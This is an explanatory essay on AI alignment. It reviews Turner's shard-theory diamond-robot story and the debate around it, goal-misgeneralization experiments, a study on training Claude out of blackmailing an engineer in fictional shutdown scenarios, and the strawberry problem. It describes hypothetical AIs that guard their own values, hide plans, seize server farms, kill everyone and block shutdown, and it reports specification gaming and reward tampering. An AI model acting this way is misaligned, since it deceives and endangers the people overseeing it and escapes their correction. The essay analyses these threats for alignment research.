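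The trainers also want the robot to prefer more diamonds to fewer. Turner thinks this will partly happen without special effort, because the parts of the shard that pursue diamonds more aggressively will earn reward more often. The trainers also offer the robot gambles. For example, they penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50 percent chance of five, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average. A robot that valued *n* diamonds at √*n* would refuse this gamble, because √2 is about 1.41 and half of √5 is about 1.12. Rewarding the gamble therefore pushes the robot toward choosing by the expected number of diamonds, as a diamond maximizer would, at least in choices that resemble the ones in training. Turner notes that, as a side effect, the robot may come to care somewhat more about reward.

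The robot is rewarded for being near diamonds, but Wentworth pointed out in a comment that it is never rewarded for creating them. Turner agreed that the trainers could add diamond-making to the tasks, but he thought it would probably emerge even if they didn't. He gave himself as an example, since he would like to see people build Dyson swarms (huge numbers of solar collectors around a star) although nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

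In the last part of the story, the robot becomes intelligent enough to think about its own mind and training. It sees that further updates could make it care less about diamonds, which would lead to fewer diamonds, so it takes precautions, such as going back to a saved copy of itself if its values start to change. By then it has other shards, including one for seeking power and weaker ones for reward, winning games and human approval. It hides its plans until it can take over the world's server farms and kill everyone, and it can then improve itself without competition. Its shards still sometimes work against each other. For example, it might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss a chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else, when it could have done both by acquiring those first. All the powerful shards can gain from ending such conflicts, so they settle on a single utility function that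 gives weight to each of them, which Turner calls a values handshake. The most aggressive diamond-seeking parts have the most influence on the result, and the AI makes an enormous number of diamonds.

### How the story claims to avoid ontology identification

In Turner's story, nobody writes a definition of diamond, so people don't have to know what diamonds are ultimately made of. The trainers only have to recognize a diamond when they put one in front of the robot. The robot steers toward whatever its world model represents as a diamond, and it steers more strongly the better something fits that representation. It therefore heads for typical diamonds, and no one has to decide beforehand how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms count. A robot that learned about diamonds from stones in a laboratory would presumably steer only weakly toward a jar of neopentane, although the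 gas adds to the score under Yudkowsky's formula.

The trainers don't have to find the concept of diamond in the agent's model either, because the training update does it. An input gains weight when it is active during rewarded actions, and loses weight when it is also active during penalized ones. If someone shuffled and renamed the three inputs in the small policy, the arithmetic would be the same, and the input that tracked diamonds would still come to control the policy's actions. In a deep network, the algorithm passes corrections back through every layer, so the concept of diamond can be anywhere and can have a form that no person would recognize, as long as a small change in the weights can connect it to the robot's actions.

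Turner's trainers therefore don't need a reporter like ARC's. They may look inside the network to check their work, but the method doesn't require them to understand what they find.

In the comments, Turner argued that his story needs good feedback only in the situations that come up in training, not a rule that correctly grades every plan the AI could imagine. He considered such a rule hopeless.

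Turner expects even an intelligent agent with a diamond shard to reject plans to fool itself with something that activates its concept of diamond more strongly than any real diamond does. He compares the agent to a person who values time with friends. The plan that would make that person's future self feel most certain of being with friends would probably be a vivid daydream. The person doesn't want this, because they judge the plan now, by their present values, and can see that it involves no friends.

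As broader evidence that definitions are unnecessary, Turner pointed out that some people grow to love diamonds without extremely precise rewards or special brain circuits for valuing them. But this is evidence about human brains, and Turner acknowledged that AI systems will not learn in exactly the same way.

### What Turner does not claim

In a note he added in December 2022, Turner wrote that the story "is not trying to get a diamond maximizer". He thinks it would be extremely hard to make an agent that, after reflecting on its values, optimizes one simple quantity such as diamonds, and he calls such an agent "anti-natural". He also came to think that maximizing diamond was the wrong problem to pose. The AI in his story makes a great many diamonds but also cares about power, games and other things.

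He also said he had made up many of the details and that a lot of them would turn out to be wrong. He meant the story as a template that he expected to work for some reasonable set of design choices. He thought people were more likely to build AGI through language models, but he was more comfortable reasoning about reinforcement learning. When a commenter worried that training a physical robot would be too slow to compete with other methods, he replied that competitiveness was not the point. If the story works at all, then rewarding the AI when something good happens, which researchers had been quick to dismiss as naive, can be enough.

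He listed five open questions:

1. Is the shard theory picture broadly right?
2. How can trainers make sure that the concept of diamond forms?
3. How can they make sure that the diamond shard forms?
4. How can they make sure that the shard generalizes, and connects to the agent's understanding of itself in a way that stops other shards from removing it?
5. How can they avoid a catastrophic change of ontology when the agent starts to think about itself?

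Turner thought researchers could study how the concept and the shard form in existing systems, because both form early in training. He cited experiments in which neural networks with different designs learned to classify the same images in a similar order, and the stronger networks went on to learn more. If that holds generally, researchers can use small networks to predict how the early training of large ones will go. He expected the fourth question to need a better theory of how values form, and the fifth to need more thought.

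Soares disagreed about how hard the diamond shard would be to form. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he predicted that the AI would instead acquire goals about glittering things or about being near diamond. Turner replied that this was a research question rather than a fatal flaw. He did agree with another commenter that shard theory has a substantial gap, because it explains little about how simple reflexes develop into shards that plan and negotiate.

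### Work on shards since 2022

In a 2023 interview with AXRP, Pope said that people's values consist partly of which plans occur to them and partly of their preferences among those plans. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body into the street, though that would also get her out. If Pope is right, a diamond shard could influence an AI's decisions before the AI compares any options.

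Turner moved from theory to experiments. He later explained that he had got stuck in the introductory material and had not yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real networks. He and several colleagues studied a network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team could redirect the mouse by changing particular parts of the network's internal activity. Turner thought they had found shards, because the network seemed to have more than one goal, and the layout of the maze affected which goal controlled the mouse.

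According to *Team Shard*, a page from the MATS mentoring programme for alignment researchers, shard theory helped produce steering vectors. These are fixed lists of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Turner and Cloud, who lead the team, also list a method that controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Such a method might help trainers make a diamond shard form where they want it, though the team has mostly applied its methods to other problems, such as making a language model forget dangerous skills. In 2026 the page still invited theory-minded applicants to help formalize shard theory, which had no agreed mathematical definition of a shard.

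Turner still thinks that, without special effort, reinforcement learning will not produce an AI whose main goal is its own reward signal. He accepts that language models often engage in specification gaming, which means completing a task in a way their trainers did not intend, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to a test. But he distinguishes this from pursuing reward itself. As evidence that language models don't pursue reward, he cites an Anthropic experiment on an older version of Claude, which by his count changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

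By 2025, he had withdrawn one of his arguments from 2022. He had assumed that an AI could not start out by seeking reward, because it would not know about reward until later in training. But a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before it is first rewarded, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the beginning. This also weakens the early part of the diamond story, where the updates change the robot's real motives only because it does not yet know that it is in training.

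## Whether a learned concept can replace a definition

In Turner's story, a learned concept of diamond takes the place of a definition, and reward ties the robot's decisions to it. For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. Pretraining gives the network a concept of diamond close to the human one.
2. Reward attaches to that concept, and not to something that merely accompanies diamonds in training.
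3. The attachment survives when the agent's concepts change.
4. The agent does not go looking for things that set off its concept of diamond without being diamonds.

Critics disputed all four, mostly in comments on Turner's post and on Soares's reply to it.

### Whether the network's concept matches ours

Turner relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis to get a humanlike concept of diamond. One commenter thought he had vastly overestimated how natural that concept is, but didn't have time to write a full response.

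The experiments Turner cited in support are indirect evidence, because they compare the order in which different networks learn to classify images. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* quotes the experimenters as saying they failed to find a real dataset on which networks differ in this order. They were able to build artificial datasets on which the shared order disappeared, and they found that other kinds of learning algorithm may learn the same images in a different order. The result may therefore hold only for neural networks, but this matters little for Turner's proposal, which is to train one. A bigger problem is that two networks can learn the same pictures early for different reasons. One might learn to classify a cut stone on black velvet by its sparkle, and another by its outline.

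Looking inside a network gives more direct evidence. The mouse-and-cheese network that Turner's team studied, which has 3.5 million weights, comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). During its training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of the channels, which the team picked out by eye, the high numbers were where the cheese was. When the researchers moved the cheese, the high numbers moved with it, even to places where the cheese had never been in training.

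To check that the mouse used these channels, the team copied their contents from one maze into another and recorded the mouse's most likely move at the junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, that move changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The 11 percent would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they are not a perfectly clean cheese concept. Still, it counts in Turner's favour that a network that had only seen cheese in one corner learned to track it anywhere. The mouse's task is much easier than the diamond robot's, though, because cheese in this game is always the same little picture and there are no convincing fakes.

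Wentworth raised a different difficulty in the comments. An agent that gets the concept of diamond from pretraining still has to build goals such as "approach a diamond" or "make diamond" from smaller concepts, much as a speaker builds a sentence from words. The length of the sentence for each possible goal is what matters. "Real diamonds, and fakes good enough to fool most people" may be about as natural a concept as "diamond", because both kinds of stone are used in the same sort of jewellery and people treat them alike. Turner replied that he already thought of it this way. His robot has learned how to approach things by copying people, so "if there is a diamond, approach it" should be a short sentence.

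Another critic thought the problem might be too many natural concepts rather than too few. If there are only a handful, trainers can push the network in roughly the right direction and it will settle on the nearest one. But if there are many, packed close together, the network will be near one almost wherever the trainers push it, and nothing will favour the intended one. Small errors in the rewards could then easily shift the agent's goal to a neighbouring concept.

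### Whether reward attaches to diamonds or to something near them

Soares predicted that the robot would learn to want glittering things or nearness to diamond "rather than" diamond itself. Turner asked why it would not want them in addition to diamond, but he did call a badly formed diamond shard one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong.

The best-known evidence for Soares's side comes from a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put it in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

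*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that keep their skills in new surroundings but use them to pursue the wrong goal. To distinguish this from ordinary failure, the paper estimates the probability that a given path came from a goal-seeking agent rather than a policy with no goal. It tests this method in a small grid world by moving either the goal or the starting point. A path that ran efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, while a path that got stuck because the start had moved had a probability of 0.07. An AI that competently collected glittering things instead of diamonds would resemble the agent on the efficient path.

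The same team produced several other wrong goals:

- They trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The training data had never distinguished colour from shape, so it didn't settle which choice was right.
- In a game with keys and chests, the agent got rewards only for opening chests, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Now and then it got distracted by the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying.
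- The CoinRun agent seems to have learned two wrong goals at once. It has one component that picks actions and another that estimates how much reward is coming. The estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible, and they peaked just in front of the wall. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, the component that picks actions carried on to the right every time, in all 114 trials.

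Turner's contrast cases are meant for this problem, and they work well in CoinRun. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in testing. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. As Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

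These remedies depend on somebody noticing that the coin and the right-hand end always go together. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), describes a method that needs less foresight. Its standard agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then reached a randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent reached it in 55.50 percent, and the researchers thought the small difference might come only from avoiding lava and monsters. They then let an agent using their own algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), keep learning in levels with moved coins but without any information about reward. In a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin. The method still requires experience of levels in which the coin is not at the right-hand end.

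In the maze experiment, Mini and colleagues also measured the mouse's mixture of goals, using about 5,000 mazes with a junction where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. They could predict whether it would do so with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the cheese to the junction, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the junction. The straight-line distance to the junction mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, so the mouse seems to respond to cheese that looks close, even when the walking route is long.

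Turner's phrase "in addition to" therefore looks right for this network, which learned to seek both the cheese and the corner. But Soares's worry is also reasonable, since the mouse failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of these mazes.

Soares also doubted that such training would produce a generally intelligent AI. He thought that rewards for approaching diamonds would yield an unintelligent robot, and that once the trainers added tasks that required thinking, the rewards would also promote goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner accepted that other shards would develop, but his curriculum already included such tasks, and every one of them ended at a diamond. He also thought rewards could take the robot beyond its human teachers by rearranging skills it had copied from them. He compared this to simple statistical formulas, which often outperform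 human experts, perhaps because experts are good at spotting which factors matter but bad at weighing them.

### When trainers reward the wrong thing

Contrast cases work only if the trainers judge them correctly, and Wentworth considered this dependence the story's main fatal flaw. He argued that if some judgments are wrong, the AI's representation of how the trainers judge will fit the rewards better than its concept of diamond does, so training will strengthen that representation instead.

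Pope replied that learners rarely infer the hidden source of their feedback. He noted that people learn about their brain's reward circuitry by reading about it, not by experiencing rewards, and that neural networks readily memorize exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding a more complicated rule that covers every case. Wentworth partly agreed, but answered that the AI needs to learn only the simple patterns in people's mistakes, and that such patterns usually exist. He recalled an experiment in which people judged whether a robotic grabber had grasped a ball, and the AI learned to hold the grabber in front of the ball so that it looked like a grasp.

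Turner asked what kind of mistake would be harmful. If the trainers rewarded 99 percent of approaches to cut gems but only 90 percent of approaches to uncut ones, the robot would presumably come to prefer cut gems somewhat, which hardly seems fatal. Wentworth replied that failing to reward an approach to a real diamond is usually harmless, and that the dangerous error is rewarding approaches to something that isn't a diamond, such as a convincing fake.

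The small policy that learned to approach diamonds can illustrate this if it has a fourth input, which equals 1 for anything a trainer would take for a diamond at a glance. Each batch again contains 20 diamonds, 10 sapphires, 10 large shiny objects and 10 small dull ones. In two of the three versions below, the batch also contains two small, shiny fakes. The table shows the results after ten updates.

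| | No fakes in training | Trainers reward the fakes by mistake | Trainers spot and penalize the fakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of "is a diamond" | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Weight of "looks like a diamond" | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Chance of approaching a diamond | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Chance of approaching a fake | 40% | 60% | 24% |

The three policies behave almost identically around real diamonds, so a trainer who tested only those would not see the difference. Two wrong rewards per batch are enough to make "looks like a diamond" the stronger motive, and the chance of approaching a fake keeps rising with further training because each approach still earns a reward. But the diamond weight doesn't collapse. In this example the mistakes gradually shift the balance between two motives, which is closer to what Turner and Pope expected than to a complete takeover. This is weak evidence about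 networks with billions of weights, though, because the policy here has only four.

Wentworth expected the advantage of a better-fitting motive to grow exponentially with the number of cases that only it predicts. If each rewarded fake doubled the odds in its favour, ten fakes would multiply them by 1,024. Turner had assumed that the diamond shard would weaken smoothly as mistakes became more common. He also thought other tasks would dilute the error, since a robot that hunts for diamonds in a text adventure never sees a fake stone. Neither offered experimental evidence for these guesses. Wentworth later said that exponential growth wasn't obvious and that his argument didn't depend on it, because there were many other ways in which rewarding a proxy could produce an agent that wants the proxy.

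They also disagreed about whether a mixture of motives is reassuring. Pope expected many shards, each with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. He guessed that the AI would prefer nicely cut stones to giant slabs of pure diamond, because human trainers tend to think of diamonds as pieces of art. Wentworth answered that if every shard is slightly wrong, there is probably some plan that satisfies them all and makes no diamond, because imperfect stand-ins for the same thing tend to fail together. Turner thought that with more motives, at least one was more likely to be right. He also said he would much rather be certain of 10 percent of the future than have a 20 percent chance of all of it, so partial success appealed to him more than it might to others.

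### When the agent's concepts change

Turner himself raised a difficulty about the agent's idea of what it is. Suppose the AI believes it is a robot, and training has given it motives such as being near diamonds. It then learns that it is a program running across many machines in a server farm. It is unclear what it would mean for such a program to be near a diamond, and Turner didn't know whether the motive would still activate properly.

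This is utility rebinding again, but here the agent's model of itself has changed while its model of diamond has not. A motive for diamonds to exist would be more likely to survive the discovery than a motive for being near them, because it doesn't involve the agent. But Turner's trainers reward the agent for being near diamonds.

Turner relies on the diamond concept's head start in earning reward to keep stranger concepts from taking over. One commenter found this plausible but worried it might not work. In that case, the agent's own wish to keep its concept of diamond might be the only thing stopping a move to more alien concepts, and an agent can't act on such a wish until it understands its training fairly well.

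A longer comment on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* disputes the assumption behind the head start, that what a network learns early shapes what it learns later. The commenter expected this effect, called path dependence, to fade as networks grow. In a very large network, each update changes the weights only slightly, so the effects of successive updates roughly add up and their order matters little. Each update also strengthens every input that would have helped, whether or not it belongs to the shard that made the decision. The commenter suspected that large networks generalize well because they keep a mix of all the explanations that fit the data. A network like that would strengthen a strange new concept along with the old one if both predicted the reward.

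The commenter acknowledged that developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might restore the effect, and that trainers could perhaps use bigger updates. But the commenter thought it seemed "too good to be true" that the ways real training differs from ideal learning were exactly the ones alignment needs. Turner replied that he saw nothing suspicious in this, because effective learning algorithms may well have properties that people want, especially if some humans have those properties through the way their brains learn.

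The head start also offers little protection against a competing concept that the network has from the beginning. Turner wants a network with rich concepts from pretraining, and such a network would probably have the concept "looks like a diamond" before its first reward.

Soares's other main objection is that the AI's motives may change once it begins to think about them. Many human values are active only in certain situations. He suggested that people probably couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand people one after another, but that they can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices the inconsistency might decide to care more about people who are out of sight, or that their concern for people in front of them was excessive. The outcome depends on how the person happens to resolve such conflicts, not simply on which feeling is stronger. A person may greatly enjoy mocking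 a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection to act on the unease. Soares saw no argument that an AI with many shards would settle on diamonds in particular.

Turner answered that an AI governed mainly by its diamond shard would reject any new goal that led to fewer diamonds. He said different shards could also trade, such as by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. He conceded that, to survive, a shard must be active across many situations, including when the AI is reflecting, and not just strong in one. He still thought Soares's worry was legitimate, and said the question needed more serious thinking, such as developing a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

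Turner's argument is convincing if the diamond shard is already in charge when reflection begins, but Soares doubted that it would be. One commenter predicted that the final goal would mostly reflect whichever shards were most closely tied to the AI's planning, such as a drive to do science or gain power. A liking for diamonds might be more like the urge to eat ice cream when you see it, which people tend to plan around and don't usually treat as a deep value. Another commenter suggested that trainers prompt the AI to reflect and reward it for concluding that it wanted more diamonds. That could work only while the AI's stated conclusions were its real ones.

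The commenters also argued about what human history implies. One asked whether people will stop having children as they get smarter, just because evolution also gave them curiosity and a liking for sex. Another replied that people with more education and income already tend to have fewer children and spend the effort on other things they enjoy. When the birth rate is below replacement, some people still have children, but over enough generations the number of descendants tends toward zero. Whether this evidence is encouraging depends on how much of the original goal one needs to keep.

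An agent that wants to keep its values may still fail to keep them. Turner wrote that he had told himself not to open web pages because they would change his values in ways he didn't endorse, and that this only sometimes stopped him.

### Whether the agent would fool itself

Turner argues that an agent won't seek out false triggers for its own concepts, just as a person who values friends has no interest in a vivid daydream about them. He also asks why anyone would want to get shot while falsely believing they had solved all the world's problems.

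Turner worked through an example of a flawed concept, in which the part of the network that recognizes diamonds responds very strongly to plans that produce certain diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. If the AI ever considered such a plan in detail, it might choose it. But a reflective AI can predict, without considering the details, that pursuing this sort of plan would not lead to diamonds, so it never examines one closely. Turner's general point was that an agent's values guide its search for plans, rather than acting as a judge that the rest of the agent is trying to trick.

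One commenter asked how this differed from ordinary careful thought. A person who wants to help others might predict that thinking much longer about how to do it would lead them to waste their life on philosophy or fall for a clever but bad argument. By Turner's reasoning, they should refuse to think longer, yet thinking longer is often a good idea. In the limit, an agent that considers every possible plan and picks the most appealing one does the same thing as an agent that deliberately looks for the plan most likely to fool it. Turner said he was confident the two were different and had been trying to explain why in his later posts. He acknowledged elsewhere that he did not yet have a general rule for which plans an agent would decline to evaluate.

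An agent can unintentionally exploit its own errors. Suppose every available plan would produce the same amount of diamond, and the agent's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of one tonne. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will seem about 1.5 tonnes better than it is, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 tonnes better, and the best of a million about 4.9 tonnes better. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and Turner expected it to affect agents slightly. In this example his lack of concern seems justified, because searching 100,000 times as many plans only about triples the error.

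Rare but enormous errors behave differently. Suppose one plan in a million resembles the bacteria plan and gets an absurdly high score. An agent that samples 1,000 plans at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, while an agent that samples a million has a 63 percent chance. Turner would reply that a sensible agent doesn't sample plans at random, and that it can learn to recognize the types of plan it judges badly. The disagreement is therefore about how well an agent can predict its own mistakes.

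A false trigger can easily control the maze network's behaviour. Mini and colleagues changed one of the 32,768 numbers in a layer, in a channel that tracks the cheese, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding spot and ignored the real cheese. This didn't always work. Changing all 11 cheese-tracking channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. The mouse could not think about its own concept of cheese or choose whether to have it triggered, so the experiment doesn't show what a more reflective agent would do.

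### How far trained values carry over in language models

Much of the newer evidence comes from language models, which learn many human concepts in pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix misbehavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three such tests. Amounts of data are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

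| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its values | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

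The advice was the least similar to the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests, and it gave better results on a separate, broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in that kind of assessment. Anthropic had used such dilemmas in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

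The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered most. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

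Turner finds it encouraging that a small amount of training can change behaviour in very different situations if the model already has the relevant concepts. But his robot's training looks more like the direct method, because it rewards the right behaviour in particular scenes and never gives reasons. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that training seems to work best when it also teaches the principles behind them. The direct method also made the test misleading, because a trainer who saw near-perfect results in the practised scenes would have been wrong to conclude that the model had acquired the intended values.

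One result resembles Turner's server farm. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model was no longer acting as the character its safety training had shaped. If so, a different identity was enough to weaken the model's values, even though the network and the dilemma were the same.

The experiments test some of the four premises better than others. The maze network suggests that training can produce a usable concept of a simple object. CoinRun shows that reward can train an agent to pursue the wrong thing, and that a little varied training can fix this when someone knows what to vary. The Claude experiments show that trained values can last through more training, but that a different name can weaken them. None of these experiments put an agent through a change as large as learning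 that it is not a robot, and none tested whether an agent that understood the flaws in its own concepts would avoid those flaws.

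## The strawberry problem adds a demand to stop

An AI would pass the diamond test if it kept valuing diamonds through every change in its surroundings and concepts. It would never have to stop, because a diamond maximizer's work is never finished. The strawberry problem sets a goal that an AI can finish, and requires the AI to stop once it has.

In the 2018 conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky worded the task as "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level". He then added that the strawberries must go on a plate and that the AI must not destroy the universe. Soares later tightened that last condition to "and then do nothing else".

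Soares also explained what each part tests. Copying at the level of cells requires the AI to be very capable. If it copies a strawberry rather than doing something else, its designers have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is either corrigible (disposed to let people correct it or shut it down) or very well aligned with a delicate human notion of inaction.

These requirements are difficult only in combination. A kitchen robot can put two ordinary strawberries on a plate and stop, but it is too weak to do anything worse. The last requirement tests corrigibility only indirectly, because an AI could stop once the strawberries were on the plate but resist anyone who tried to interrupt it before then.

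### Copying a strawberry cell by cell

Copying a strawberry's cells would take new biotechnology but is clearly physically possible. Matching its molecules too is much less clearly possible. A 15-gram strawberry is mostly water and contains about 5 × 10²³ molecules. A molecule in liquid water drifts about a tenth of a millimetre in a second, roughly the width of a strawberry cell, so two berries that matched molecule for molecule would stop matching almost at once. Plant cells stay where they grow because stiff walls hold them to their neighbours. If the cells average a tenth of a millimetre across, the berry has about 15 million of them.

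Adult hermaphrodites of the roundworm *C. elegans* are almost cell-for-cell copies of one another. Nearly all have the same 959 body cells in much the same arrangement. A strawberry has about 15,000 times as many cells, and its growth is far less regular. Growers routinely produce genetically identical strawberry plants from runners, but two berries on the same plant still differ in size and shape. Biologists have grown tomato fruit in the laboratory from parts of flowers, without the rest of the plant, but controlling where every cell of a fruit ends up is far beyond this technique.

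One commenter on an alignment forum argued that the task needs a huge amount of ordinary research but no breakthrough. The commenter proposed starting from two genetically identical ovules, stripping the genome to the minimum, and growing both strawberries in a tightly controlled environment, using light to trigger cell division. The commenter guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years. Another commenter objected that tiny differences would grow with each division, so the equipment would have to monitor the cells and correct them as they grew. The first commenter agreed. With or without that correction, the AI would have to do research that nobody has done.

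Yudkowsky didn't define "identical" any further. A judge would have to decide how far apart two matching cells may be, and whether they must be the same size. The diamond formula leaves fewer such decisions.

### Why Soares thinks diamonds are easier

In his follow-up post, Soares called the diamond task simpler for two reasons. It requires designers to direct an AI toward a concept they have chosen, but it doesn't require corrigibility. And "diamond" is a much simpler concept than "strawberry" or "cellularly identical".

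Soares expects corrigibility to be hard because he thinks training for it will stop working when an AI becomes generally capable. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, which the company counts as accepting shutdown. It also learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, which the company counts as having a low impact. Then the AI's abilities extend far beyond its training. It can still use what it learned about understanding the world accurately, but accepting removal conflicts with almost any goal, so Soares expects the AI to drop that habit. His prediction rests mainly on an analogy with human evolution.

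His ranking is less obvious to someone who has to build the AI. A diamond maximizer must keep its goal as its abilities grow, for as long as it exists, while the strawberry AI needs to keep its goal only until the job is done. A designer might also hope to get the strawberries from a system that is brilliant at plant biology and not much else, though Soares thinks that an AI able to master a field like bioengineering will probably be general enough to threaten the whole world. In a 2017 talk that MIRI published, he said that, however large a computer he had, he could not build an AI for tasks like putting a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects or maximizing the diamond in the universe.

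### Why a goal that can be finished doesn't end

Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if two identical strawberries are on the plate and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that they are there. The AI can never be quite certain that they are, since a sensor may have miscounted the cells or somebody may eat a strawberry.

| What the AI does after plating the strawberries | Probability of success |
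| --- | --- |
| Switches itself off | 0.999 |
| Installs more sensors and posts guards | 0.9999 |
| Builds a fortress and copies itself to run it | 0.999999 |

The guards add only 0.0009 to the expected utility, but the utility function doesn't subtract anything for the resources they use, so the AI posts them. For the same reason, it then builds the fortress and continues as long as it can find anything that helps. Yudkowsky's list of what an AI might do to make sure of its strawberries included building other superintelligences, preventing its own shutdown, and surrounding the plate with giant fortresses.

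He had used the same kind of utility function in an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, where the task was to fill a cauldron. He remarked that it seems harmless because it is much narrower than an instruction never to let a human come to harm. Soares illustrated the problem with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. A broom that is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full will keep fetching water, in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

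If the goal only requires the strawberries to be on the plate for one second, the AI no longer has a reason to post guards, because nothing that happens afterwards can undo the success. But it still can't be sure that the strawberries were identical. If each pair has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a hidden flaw, a second pair raises the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.999999, and a third raises it further, so the AI keeps making pairs until strawberries fill the world.

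A designer could instead tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 0.999 chance of success. That permits both the modest plan and the fortress, so the result depends on how the AI chooses among acceptable plans. MIRI researchers use the term "mild optimization" for the unsolved problem of getting an AI not to try too hard.

### Adding a deadline

A deadline may not be enough to make the AI stop. Suppose that its utility is 1 if the strawberries are on the plate at noon on Friday and 0 otherwise. The AI then has no reason to defend the plate after that, and no time for projects that take longer than a week. But inventing the necessary biotechnology may take years, and a deadline that leaves enough time for the research also leaves time to protect the plate with guards and fortresses. Whatever the AI sets up before the deadline may also keep running afterwards.

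After the deadline, every action has the same expected utility, so the AI is indifferent between acting and stopping, and what it does depends on how its program breaks ties. Even a slight doubt about the time removes this indifference. If the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is fast and the deadline has not yet passed, and guards would in that case raise the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, then posting them adds 0.000001 × 0.0009, or about one billionth, to its expected utility. Nothing else affects the total, so the AI keeps its guards. AIXI-atomic went wrong in the same way, acting on a hypothesis it considered very unlikely because its actions made no difference under any other.

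### Adding a penalty for side effects

The designers could subtract a penalty from the utility, proportional to how much the AI changes the rest of the world. Suppose they can measure this change, and that a quiet laboratory causes 10 units of it, guards bring the total to 100, and the fortress brings it to a million. The table shows the AI's expected utility for four penalties per unit, with the highest in each column in bold.

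| Plan | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.0001 | Penalty 10⁻⁷ | Penalty 10⁻¹¹ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing at all | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet laboratory | −1.001 | **0.998** | 0.998999 | 0.999 |
| Laboratory and guards | −19 | 0.9899 | **0.99989** | 0.9999 |
| Laboratory and fortress | −199,999 | −99 | 0.899999 | **0.999989** |

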